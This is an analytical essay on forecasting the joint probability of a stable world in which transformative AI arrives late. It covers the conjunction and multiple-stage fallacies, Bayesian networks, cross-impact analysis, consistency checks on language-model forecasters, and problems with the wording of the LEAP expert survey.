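A stable world with late AI has fewer conditions, but their probabilities are lower. Suppose democratic stability has a probability of 0.8, the absence of a major shock 0.7, and AI arriving after 2050 0.3. The joint probability must then lie between the Fréchet limits of 0 and 0.3, and it would be 0.168 if the conditions were independent.

The chain rule can start with the least likely condition. The joint probability is then 0.3 times the share of late-AI worlds that are both stable and calm. Under full independence that share is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, the same as in all worlds. Holding the overall figure at 56% shows what any other answer implies about worlds where AI comes early:

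| Late-AI worlds that are stable and calm | Joint probability | Early-AI worlds that are stable and calm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 80% |
| 40% | 0.12 | 63% |
| 56% | 0.168 | 56% |
| 75% | 0.225 | 48% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 37% |

The last column helps check whether a forecaster's estimates are consistent. A forecaster who says 40% because wars delay AI is also saying that most early-AI worlds are stable. If they expect early AI to be turbulent, they must revise at least one estimate, possibly one of the marginal probabilities.

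Stability and calm are hard to judge together, but a forecaster can judge each separately within the late-AI worlds. Suppose democracies survive in 90% of those worlds and no shock occurs in 70%. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves that the Fréchet bounds also hold for conditional probabilities, so between 60% and 70% of late-AI worlds are both stable and calm. Multiplying by the 0.3 probability of late AI gives a joint probability between 0.18 and 0.21. Without the two extra judgments, the interval would be 0 to 0.3.

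Whether 40% or 75% is nearer the truth depends mostly on why AI is late. The next table gives two forecasters the same 30% for late AI and the same view of what each kind of delay looks like. They differ only in how they divide the 30 points among the routes to delay:

| Why AI is late | Share stable and calm | Forecaster who expects disasters | Forecaster who expects a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
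| Technical limits | 60% | 14 points | 9 points |
| Agreed slowdown | 90% | 4 points | 19 points |
| War, crash or other major shock | 0% | 12 points | 2 points |
| Joint probability | | 12% | 22.5% |

Anyone comparing only their timelines would think that the two agreed.

### Shocks, slowdowns and the arrival of AI

The zero in the last row is true by definition, because the scenario excludes shocks that delay AI. How many points belong in that row depends on how much a shock would slow AI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI's time horizon, which is METR's measure of the length of the tasks AI can complete. In the model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon, and the delays are longest for long tasks and high standards of reliability. A war over Taiwan or a collapse in investment would therefore delay the most demanding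 milestones most.

The model assumes that AI can't speed up its own software research enough to make up for missing chips. This assumption looked safer in 2025 than it does after METR's study of Anthropic. If AI is already doing much of the research, a chip shortage in 2030 would delay transformative AI by less than the model implies, and fewer of the scenarios in which AI arrives late would involve a war. The timing of the shock matters too, because a war in 2045 can't have delayed an AI that arrived in 2032.

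Causation can also run from AI to the economy. In the background summary for a Manifold question about US recessions, an anonymous user writes that a drop in AI spending could be enough to start one, since other parts of the economy are too strained to make up for it. An ordinary recession is well short of the 10% falls in output that Barro and Ursúa counted as collapses. But if a plan sets a low threshold for an economic shock, a slump in AI investment could both delay AI and end the period of stability.

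Tension short of war may instead bring transformative AI sooner. When *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts what informed their forecasts, some mentioned the prospect of an AI race between the United States and China, and some mentioned US federal actions that had shortened their timelines. If rivalry brings AI sooner, good relations between the great powers are more likely in worlds where AI comes late than in worlds where it comes early.

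An agreed slowdown needs good relations, or at least governments that can bargain and keep their word. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which outside assessors estimate the risk at each AI company and the government caps it. At full speed, the rapid climb to very advanced AI takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which the regime cuts to about 40%. These figures are illustrative inputs rather than estimates, but the example shows how a slowdown can affect two conditions, by delaying AI and by preventing some of the shocks that rushed AI development would have caused.

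However, the pause in that calculation lasts only 12 months, which hardly matters over a mid-century horizon. A pause of decades might follow a disaster that frightened governments into it, in which case political stability would already have failed. The table's 90% applies to agreements that governments reach before such a disaster, and these may be less common.

AI can also cause the shock, and very little of that risk can exist in worlds where powerful AI never appears. In the illustration with a 30% risk of a major shock, if 8 of the 30 percentage points come from transformative AI itself and the other 22 apply equally to all worlds, a late-AI world has a 78% chance of avoiding a major shock instead of 70%. The risk that weaker AI helps someone make a pathogen would still reduce that chance.

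Early AI might also make the world more stable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that very fast growth could ease tensions between states and encourage liberalization. That could well be true once the growth has arrived, but states may also fight over who gets it first, and a scenario that requires stability throughout the period requires it during that race too.

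### What early AI might do to democracy

Garfinkel argued that democracy may depend on the value of ordinary people's labour. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) builds a broader case from a review of research on why democracy arose. On this account, elites shared power when it benefited them. They needed large armies, and most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around the time of major wars. They needed taxes to pay for those wars, and citizens asked for the vote in return. Industrial employers needed educated workers, which gave those workers bargaining power. And as wealth became easier to move abroad, its owners had less to fear from voters who might tax it.

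Transformative AI could undo much of this, because automated weapons need few soldiers and automated firms need few workers. AI could also make repression cheaper and help autocrats process information, which has been one of their weaknesses. Von Knebel considers mass automation of labour and rising inequality the greatest threats, and thinks automated armies and cheaper repression would contribute. The argument is better at explaining why rulers once gave people the vote than why they would now take it away. As Garfinkel's critics said, parties, courts and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them.

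Unemployment is a faster danger. Dorrell notes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power. Trust in political institutions fell in Greece, Portugal and Spain as unemployment rose during the eurozone crisis, but all three remained democracies. Unemployment would also reduce government revenue, about 67% of which came from taxes on employment in the United States in 2024.

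In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib think such arguments neglect what voters would do. If AI displaced most workers, nearly everyone would demand redistribution. People with redistributed income would still be the economy's main customers, so firms would keep making what people want. Even if one private company owned all the AI labour, a majority of voters could tax, regulate or take over the company, and a leader who wanted to win elections would have a strong incentive to let them.

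Goldstein and Salib also answer the comparison with oil states, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because the money comes from elsewhere. In the analysis behind that comparison, the state lives mainly on income from abroad and needs only a few people to collect it. A state that taxes AI owned by its own citizens still depends on their cooperation. Norway has great oil wealth and a responsive government. (It was also a democracy long before it found the oil, which fits Treisman's finding that old democracies are hard to break.)

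Goldstein and Salib's argument that voters can expropriate companies is a good reply to the claim that citizens who don't work must lose their influence. It is weaker against a government that stops holding fair elections. Voters can expropriate a company only while officials and soldiers carry out election results, and von Knebel worries that automated forces would obey whoever controls them. Goldstein and Salib answer that AI agents might have their own goals and come into conflict with the leaders. An army that bargains for itself would limit the ruler, but it wouldn't obviously protect human voters.

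Much therefore depends on who owns the AI. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that democracy might work very differently with one dominant government system than with many cheap models in private hands. They also defend liberal institutions as the best way to govern the far future, but expect them to need updating, perhaps radically. A country could make those changes and do well in the 22nd century, yet still fail the condition of democratic stability in 2038. Their argument is a reason to give early AI a modest but nonzero effect on old democracies, perhaps ten points over 24 years.

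Politics can also delay AI. Dorrell describes American dockworkers who won protection against fully automated equipment and Hollywood writers who won limits on AI in scriptwriting. If "late" depends on adoption in the economy, AI will more often be late in countries where unions can strike and voters can punish a government. This effect and the danger AI poses to democracy both make late AI and democratic stability more likely to occur together, but for different reasons.

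### Recording the links in a Bayesian network

With this many links, it's easy to forget one or count it twice. A forecaster can keep track of them with a diagram called a Bayesian network. Martin (2026) describes the rules in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*. Each event is a node, and arrows point to it from its parents, the events its probability directly depends on. The forecaster supplies a probability for each combination of its parents' outcomes. Leaving out an arrow between two events means claiming that neither directly affects the other. No chain of arrows may lead back to where it started.

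A small network for the joint scenario needs four events and 11 numbers, which are again only illustrative:

| Event | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No major shock | None | 70% |
| Long agreed slowdown | Shock | 20% without a shock, 10% with one |
| Late AI, no shock | Shock, slowdown | 60% with a slowdown, 20% without |
| Late AI, after a shock | Shock, slowdown | 70% with a slowdown, 30% without |
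| Democracies survive, no shock | Shock, AI | 95% if AI is late, 85% if early |
| Democracies survive, after a shock | Shock, AI | 65% if AI is late, 60% if early |

Without a shock, the probability of late AI is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28%. The joint probability is therefore 0.7 × 0.28 × 0.95, or about 19%. Including the other branches gives 80% for stability and 30% for late AI, almost exactly the marginal probabilities used earlier. Accounting for the dependence raises the joint probability only from 17% to 19%, because the shocks that delay AI largely offset the slowdowns and political effects that favour a stable world with late AI. These effects need not cancel out, as the two forecasters' estimates of 12% and 22.5% show.

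The network is more useful when news arrives, because it shows how much to revise the probability of the whole scenario, which a single figure for the joint scenario would not. If governments agree on a long slowdown, for example, the probability rises from 19% to 47%.

Networks also save work when the list of conditions is long. Specifying every combination of 17 yes-or-no conditions takes 2¹⁷ − 1 = 131,071 probabilities, but if no condition has more than two parents, 63 are enough. With four events, the number falls only from 15 to 11. Every missing arrow also has to be defensible. The small network has no arrow from democracy to the slowdown, although working politics makes agreement easier. Adding that arrow would create a loop, because the slowdown affects AI and AI affects democracy. The usual fix is to date the events, so that democracy in 2035 affects a slowdown after 2035, which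 affects democracy in 2050. Splitting the period in two takes up to 37 judgments instead of 11.

There isn't much evidence that drawing such a diagram makes forecasts better. Martin tested networks on 694,442 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, whose teams won a US government forecasting tournament. A weighted and recalibrated average of the forecasts was more accurate than any of the networks. But his networks connected features of the forecasts, such as the forecaster's past accuracy and the distance from the consensus, rather than events in the world, so the result is little evidence about how well a network of wars, pauses and elections would work.

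### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in 1966, allows loops. Experts first give each event a probability and then judge how that probability would change if each of the other events happened. This requires 272 conditional judgments for 17 events and 1,560 for 40.

The judgments must also be consistent with one another. If the probability of stability is 80%, that of late AI is 30%, and that of stability given late AI is 90%, then the probability of late AI given stability must be 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.8, or about 34%. An expert who gives 25% for that last probability contradicts the other three, which is an easy mistake to make.

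A later version, cross-impact balance analysis, replaces probabilities with rough scores. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, used it to model the world in 2040. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) divides the world into 11 systems, including type of government, conflict, the economy and information technology. Each system has three to five possible states, 45 in all. After 18 months of preliminary work, the team scored each state's influence on every state of the other systems, on a scale from −3 to 3. This took more than 1,800 judgments.

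A scenario combines one state from each system, which gives 4.05 million possible scenarios. To test one, the software adds up the scores that its states give to each possible state of each system. The scenario is consistent, and could last, if the state with the highest total for every system is the one it already contains. Only 11 scenarios passed. The software then adjusts each inconsistent scenario step by step until it reaches one of the 11, and counts how many end up at each.

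The results offer little hope of stability with limited technology. More than three million scenarios end in a group of nine similar futures that Homer-Dixon and colleagues call "Illiberal Decline", while about ten thousand end in a future with strong democracy and sustained innovation. Of the five consistent scenarios where the most others end up, four combine illiberal democracy with an unmanaged rollout of information technology. The fifth, where about 540,000 scenarios end, combines a limited rollout, the model's closest equivalent to late AI, with failed states and economic collapse.

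The count of 540,000 out of 4.05 million does not imply a 13% chance of collapse, because it gives every starting combination equal weight, including many that look nothing like the present. Splitting one state into two would also change the count. The scores are hard to interpret too. A higher score means the team was more confident about the direction of an influence, so a certain but tiny effect can outweigh a large but doubtful one. A zero can mean that there is no influence, that influences cancel, or that nobody knew.

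Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their values affect their judgments, and hope that most errors will cancel out. The errors might not cancel, because one team assigned all the scores and could have been biased in the same direction throughout. The team has promised to publish the full matrix with its reasons. Critics could then change individual scores to find out which ones link a limited rollout of technology to collapse.

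## Two opposite errors in judging many conditions at once

Every probability in a Bayesian network and every score in a cross-impact matrix comes from somebody's judgment, and people who judge several conditions at once make two opposite errors. They tend to overestimate the probability of a future they imagine as a detailed story, because added details make the story more convincing even though they make it less probable. When they instead break the future into a long list of steps and multiply their probabilities, they tend to underestimate it, because they treat the steps as more independent than they are.

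### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

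A joint scenario can't be likelier than any one of its conditions, so the second group should have given the lower figure. In *Extension Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman report that its geometric mean was more than three times as high, at 0.47% for the invasion and the break together against 0.14% for the break alone. They called this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy.

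A few months earlier they had found the same pattern among students in Vancouver. Half the students estimated a 2.2% chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. The other half estimated a 3.1% chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood.

The invasion would explain the break, and the earthquake would explain the flood. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this high probability raises their estimate of both happening. In another of their experiments, which supports this explanation, 58% of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% of a similar group made the error.

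Retellings of the Istanbul result often leave out that each forecaster saw only one question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, but the lower one may be the less accurate. Poland's government had imposed martial law seven months earlier, and forecasters asked only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of it. If so, the detailed scenario reminded the others of a real danger. But students also made the error when they saw both questions together. Of 147 asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question.

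The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig object that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary speech, and that some of these answers are therefore sensible replies to a different question. Their best evidence comes from the Linda problem, in which most people rate an outspoken former activist as more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. In one experiment, asking how many of 100 such women fit each description cut the share of wrong answers from about 85% to about 20%. The objection applies less to the Istanbul results, because the scale there was in percentages and nobody compared two descriptions. It still suggests asking, as a precaution, in how many of 100 futures a scenario comes true.

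### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Consultants sell scenario planning partly as a cure for overconfidence, since imagining several futures should make clients less sure of any one of them. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political experts' forecasts for two decades, tested the technique by having some of those experts work through detailed scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterward, the average total for Canada was 158% (Caplan, Econlib, 2006).

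The stories about Canada grew more specific, with Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces clinging to Ontario, and Alberta considering joining the United States. An expert who thinks about each in turn finds it plausible and raises its probability without lowering any other. Suppose an expert gives a break-up a 20% chance, then gives four different kinds of break-up 10% each. The chance of a break-up has doubled to 40%, and unless the expert lowers the chance of a united Canada from 80% to 60%, the total is now 120%.

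Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% and turn a 30% into a 19%, but it would not correct the figures if the exercise had inflated unlikely outcomes more than likely ones. Caplan reports that the experts raised their probabilities for events that then did not happen, so their accuracy fell. "Foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory, are usually the better forecasters, but those who specialised in the country concerned were the worst affected.

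A total of 158% is wrong whatever happens, but the evidence about accuracy is weaker. It rests on two countries, and one of them came very close to the outcome that the experts had supposedly overrated. Quebec rejected sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4% in the referendum of October 1995. If about 30,000 voters had switched sides, the same exercise might have made imagining scenarios look like a success.

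In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found a similar effect in judgments of the past. The more effort experts put into imagining alternative histories, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them. But detail can also lower estimates. In experiments that Steven Sloman and colleagues published in 2004, people judged a category less probable when the researchers spelled it out with untypical examples. A forecaster who illustrates "major war" only with a clash over Arctic fishing rights may therefore put its probability too low.

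Tetlock kept using scenarios in his later forecasting project, which taught some volunteers to generate more futures but also not to let the probabilities of a complete set of outcomes add up to more than 1. RAND and Metaculus have gone further in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a five-step process that combines scenario planning with crowd forecasts. Separating the two jobs could help, because the people who set the probabilities need not be the ones who have just worked to make the scenarios vivid.

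### Ten steps to transformative AI

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote a long chain of conditions for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges gave AGI by 2043 credences of roughly 10% to 45%. They meant AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less, and the two entrants took this to require deployment on a large scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. They then repeated the exercise for 2100:

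| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 95% |
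| War does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% | 98% |
| All steps | 0.4% | 41% |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to 1.1% by 2043, and the five possible derailments reduce that to 0.4%. On these numbers, derailments such as war and regulation hardly affect whether transformative AI is late, because it would almost certainly be late without them.

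Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 70% for war is the probability that war does not derail transformative AGI by 2042. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past 2042 at 75%, which gives a 30% chance of derailment. A planner who took the 70% as the chance of avoiding a severe war would be ten points too optimistic. The 40% is also conditional on the world being on course for transformative AGI, which they expect to frighten rival powers into rash action. In other worlds, they lean towards a risk of about 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war.

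They estimate the other derailments in much the same way. They put a depression severe enough to slow technology at about once in 200 years, or 10% in 20 years, and estimate that half of such depressions would cause a long enough delay. They allow 5% for a natural pandemic and 5% for an engineered one. The 70% for regulation is closer to a judgment that governments would act once people felt their jobs were unsafe.

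### How the steps look in late 2026

The figures for algorithms, learning and cost now look much too low. The 16% for cost came largely from estimating that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and from expecting that hardware, then about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, would improve at most a hundredfold. AI now succeeds at most of the text-based office tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, using far less computation than the brain estimate. The 60% for robots is easier to defend, since most of the measured progress has been in work done on a computer.

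War has not stopped the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan, and no pandemic or depression has intervened. That alone should raise the probabilities of the last three steps a little. If the 40% risk of a severe war is spread evenly from mid-2023 to the end of 2042, about 34% remains, and the probability for the war step rises from 70% to about 74%. The effect of regulation is harder to judge. Calls for a slowdown have grown much louder, but the Swift Centre's forecasters gave only a 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay top-expert AI by at least one year.

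Timing matters more than any of this. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would probably come near the end of the period, when even a short delay would push it past the deadline. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to assign the derailments much lower probabilities. A three-year interruption that began in 2029 would still leave about 11 years before 2043.

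The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is cautious by current standards, but its forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 50 times the 0.4% estimate. The panel's definition of AGI left out physical work and allowed AI to cost five times as much as a person. But removing the condition about robots from the chain raises the 0.4% only to 0.7%, and most of the remaining gap must come from different beliefs or from the method.

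### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a modest probability and multiplying them into a tiny one. Ten stages at 58% each come to 0.4%. The stages would have to average 93% for the outcome to have even odds. Few people feel that sure of any future event, so their cautious estimates for each stage make them very confident that the outcome won't happen.

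Nate Silver made this error in 2015, when he listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave each stage a 50% chance and multiplied them to get about 2%. These were close to marginal probabilities, but the chain rule needs the probability of surviving each stage given that Trump had survived the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of surviving the sixth is higher. If the conditional probabilities had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, the product would have been 13%.

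Some readers of the 2043 paper thought it had the same flaw. If chip production had already grown enormously, as the fifth step requires, much of it would probably be outside Taiwan, so an invasion would do less harm to AI. Yet the 30% for war relies heavily on Taiwan's present dominance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend their other conditional figures better. They say that 46% for chips and power is far above what they would give without assuming the earlier steps, and that they raised the risks of regulation, war and engineered pandemics because AGI would be close.

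The other objection is that requiring success on every step leaves out some paths. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a very capable AI can make do with clumsier robots, so success may still be possible despite a shortfall on one step. Suppose five independent quantities each have an even chance of beating their average. Their sum also has an even chance of beating its average, but the chance that all five do so is only 1 in 32. When strength on one step can compensate for weakness on another, requiring success on all five is like putting the sum's chance at 1 in 32.

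The chain also lists events that could slow AI but none that could speed it up. One reader proposed adding an international race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom, each with a 5% chance of putting AI back on course. The chance that at least one does so is about 14%, which raises the total from 0.4% to more than 14%. At 1% each, the total would still be about 3%. One of the two authors called the change "very reasonable" and agreed that it produced much higher numbers.

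Their main defence is that the framework can produce high numbers, such as the 41% for 2100. That figure does show that the method doesn't push every estimate close to zero, but the method could still be biased downwards. They dropped one step for that calculation and set another to 99%, and the result is still only about half of the expert panel's 80% for this century.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is also sound when people have measured them. An online shop can multiply the share of visitors who open a product page by the share of those who put the product in a basket and the share of those who then pay. Each share is a conditional frequency, measured among the visitors who reached that stage. Nobody has comparable data on how often worlds avoid war after inventing AGI.

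### Why the stable world with late AI invites both errors

A stable world with late AI is easy to imagine because it resembles the present. It also makes a coherent story: steady growth keeps voters content, content voters preserve their democracies, and peaceful democracies have no reason to rush a dangerous technology. Each link makes the whole scenario more convincing, just as forecasters rated a break in US-Soviet relations as more likely when the scenario also included an invasion of Poland.

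The stable scenario also requires that many things not happen. Tversky and Kahneman warn that reasoning by scenario favours an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Their example is a careful plan, whose success is easy to picture but whose failure has no single cause. Suppose 15 independent events could each upset the stable world, and each has a 5% chance of happening. A person who considers them one at a time would dismiss every one, but the chance of avoiding them all is only 46%.

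Writing out the list can then push the estimate too far the other way. Suppose the chance of a major shock is really 30%, and an analyst divides it into six kinds of war, pandemic and collapse. If the analyst gives each kind a 10% chance and treats them as independent, the chance of no major shock falls from 70% to 53%, even though the analyst has no new evidence.

The direction of the error depends on which part of the future the forecaster describes in detail:

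| What the forecaster does | Effect on the estimate for a stable world with late AI |
|---|---|
| Pictures continuity as a single story | Too high |
| Gives many separate disasters their own probabilities | Too low |
| Multiplies many conditions for stability as if they were unrelated | Too low |
| Multiplies many steps that AI must pass to arrive early | Too high |

The 2043 paper belongs in the last row, and a planner who relied on it would be too confident of having time. An appendix to the paper shows how arbitrary it can be to estimate a probability by counting scenarios. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, which would give a neutral starting guess of 2/22, or 9%. They admit that listing two without it and 20 with it would give 91%. Five of the 20 futures without transformative AGI contain a war or a deadly pandemic, so they would not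 count as stable.

### Three checks on a single forecast

A forecaster can check an estimate by separately estimating the probability that the scenario fails, preferably on another day. Suppose someone gives a stable world with late AI 45%, and later gives 70% to its failing in some way. The two add up to 115%, but the extra 15 points don't show which estimate is wrong. If the 45% came from picturing ordinary life in 2050 and the 70% from a list of disasters, the forecaster at least knows which two habits to correct for.

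Summing the partition takes more care because several conditions can fail in the same future. Sorting futures by what fails first removes this overlap. By 2050, either nothing has failed, or transformative AI came first, or a major shock came first, or a democracy broke down first. A breakdown caused by a war counts as a major shock. Suppose a forecaster gives these outcomes 35%, 40%, 20% and 20%. They also total 115%, and dividing each by 1.15 would reduce the 35% to about 30%. It's better to check which figure was too high, since Tetlock's experts made their largest errors on the outcomes they had just been imagining.

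The third check is to work through the chain in a different order. Starting with AI, a forecaster might give late AI 30%, no shock in those worlds 75%, and surviving democracies 90% given both, for a joint probability of about 20%. Starting with democracy, the same person might give its survival 80%, no shock given that 75%, and late AI given both 20%, for a joint probability of 12%. The two results would agree if the second estimate for late AI were 34% instead of 20%. The forecaster probably set that estimate too low by imagining AI companies working undisturbed and forgetting the calm worlds in which governments had agreed to slow them down.

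Regrouping the steps serves a similar purpose. A forecaster using the 2043 chain can replace its five technical steps with a single estimate of the probability that the technology would be ready by 2043 if nothing derailed it. If that estimate is 30% but the five separate estimates multiply to 1%, the forecaster should not trust either number yet.

### Running the checks on AI forecasters

Researchers can apply such checks to AI models thousands of times, and without waiting for the events. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on ten rules of probability. Four of the ten bear most directly on joint scenarios:

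| Check | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) |
| Three-step chain | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

Another of the ten covers the Fréchet limits. The team took questions from Metaculus, Manifold and news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. A language model then wrote related questions, such as the negation of a question or the combination of two, and discarded unrelated pairs. The forecasting model answered each question separately, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another. The team tested most of the models on 5,000 sets of questions.

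Answers never agree perfectly, so the team needed a measure of how bad a contradiction is. They imagined a trader who bets against the model's probabilities and calculated the largest profit the trader could guarantee whatever happened. If a model gives p to an event and q to its negation, the profit is:

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For answers of 50% and 60%, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing. Two opposites at 79% each, which have the same 158% total as Tetlock's Canadian futures, would give 0.41. An error of the same size gives a larger profit near certainty. Answers of 89% and 1% total ten points less than 100%, while 50% and 60% total ten points more, but the profit from the first pair is nearly six times as large.

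Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, and left out models that did worse than always answering 50%. Consistency on conditional probabilities correlated with accuracy at more than 0.9, while some other checks predicted accuracy poorly. One likely reason is that uninformative forecasts can easily satisfy some of the rules. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, but it fails the check on a chain of conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

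The team built a forecaster that asks a model related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. The answers became more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment but not under other rules, and the forecasts became no more accurate. This is a reason to reconsider estimates that fail a consistency check rather than just rescale them.

The models they tested date from 2024, and AI forecasters have improved a great deal since. Consistency checks are still among the few tests available for forecasts about 2050, and Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 of them on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. But their threshold is lenient for rare events. For the Istanbul averages of 0.14% and 0.47%, the same trader's calculation applied to the consequence rule gives a guaranteed profit of about 0.001, a tenth of the failure threshold. A model could therefore rate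 a joint scenario three times as likely as one of its own conditions and still pass.

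## Asking groups for scenario probabilities and reporting a range

A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still answer a different question from the one readers have in mind. This is especially likely with surveys, because the people who write the question, those who answer it and those who quote the result may each understand it differently. A range such as "5 to 35 percent" is also ambiguous, because it can describe disagreement among many people or one person's uncertainty.

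### Votes mistaken for probabilities

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of more than 300 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. In one early question, respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days and finds new cures for cancer. The institute reported in November that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

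But the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compares this to an election. A forecast that Joe Biden would get 55% of the vote in 2020 did not imply a 55% chance that he would win.

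A footnote added to the confusion by describing the question as how likely the panel was to choose "rapid". In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows that the probability of rapid progress, the probability that the panel chooses "rapid" and the share of panellists who choose it are three different quantities. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it is slower. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

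The best answer for the share of panellists also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP used squared error. If 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% would after slower progress, the answer that minimises the expected squared error is again 36%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because slower progress is more likely.

Reversing the same calculation gives an expert's credence from their answer. An expert who made those assumptions and answered 23% would believe that rapid progress was only about 4% likely. If one panellist in ten chose wrongly in either case, an answer of 23% would instead imply a credence of 16%. But few people do this algebra during a long survey, and one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question. Since nobody knows how many others misread it, no correction can recover what the experts believed.

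The institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the votes can be counted and the forecasts scored. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, added that the wording separates a stubborn panellist's own view from the group's. titotal replies that a single number can't separate the two. Someone who answers 50% might think rapid progress is as likely as not, or might think the panel will vote at random. A better survey would ask for the probability of each scenario and, separately, for a forecast of the votes.

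By early December the institute had changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It also noted that this was one of 18 questions and that its main findings had other support, which titotal accepted. The institute's 2026 question about AGI avoids the most serious part of this problem because it asks for the probability that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The experts' 80% for this century is therefore a real probability, though it is the probability of that agreement rather than of AGI itself.

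Bouchard originally objected that even the slowest scenario involved fast progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thought this was close to AGI, and in a comment on titotal's post put the probability of such capabilities by the end of 2030 well below 1 in 1,000. Respondents could not choose a scenario with less progress, and labelling this one "slow" may have shifted their sense of what was normal.

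Connacher Murphy, one of the survey's authors, replied that people who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match. The question was not meant to cover extreme outcomes, and adding scenarios would have made a long survey longer. Some panellists thought that the slow scenario had already happened, and later evidence on software supports them. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the software tasks that leading AI systems complete about half the time would have taken a person 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. Those are test tasks rather than freelance jobs, and they don't cover household robots, but 1 in 1,000 now looks far too low for the software part.

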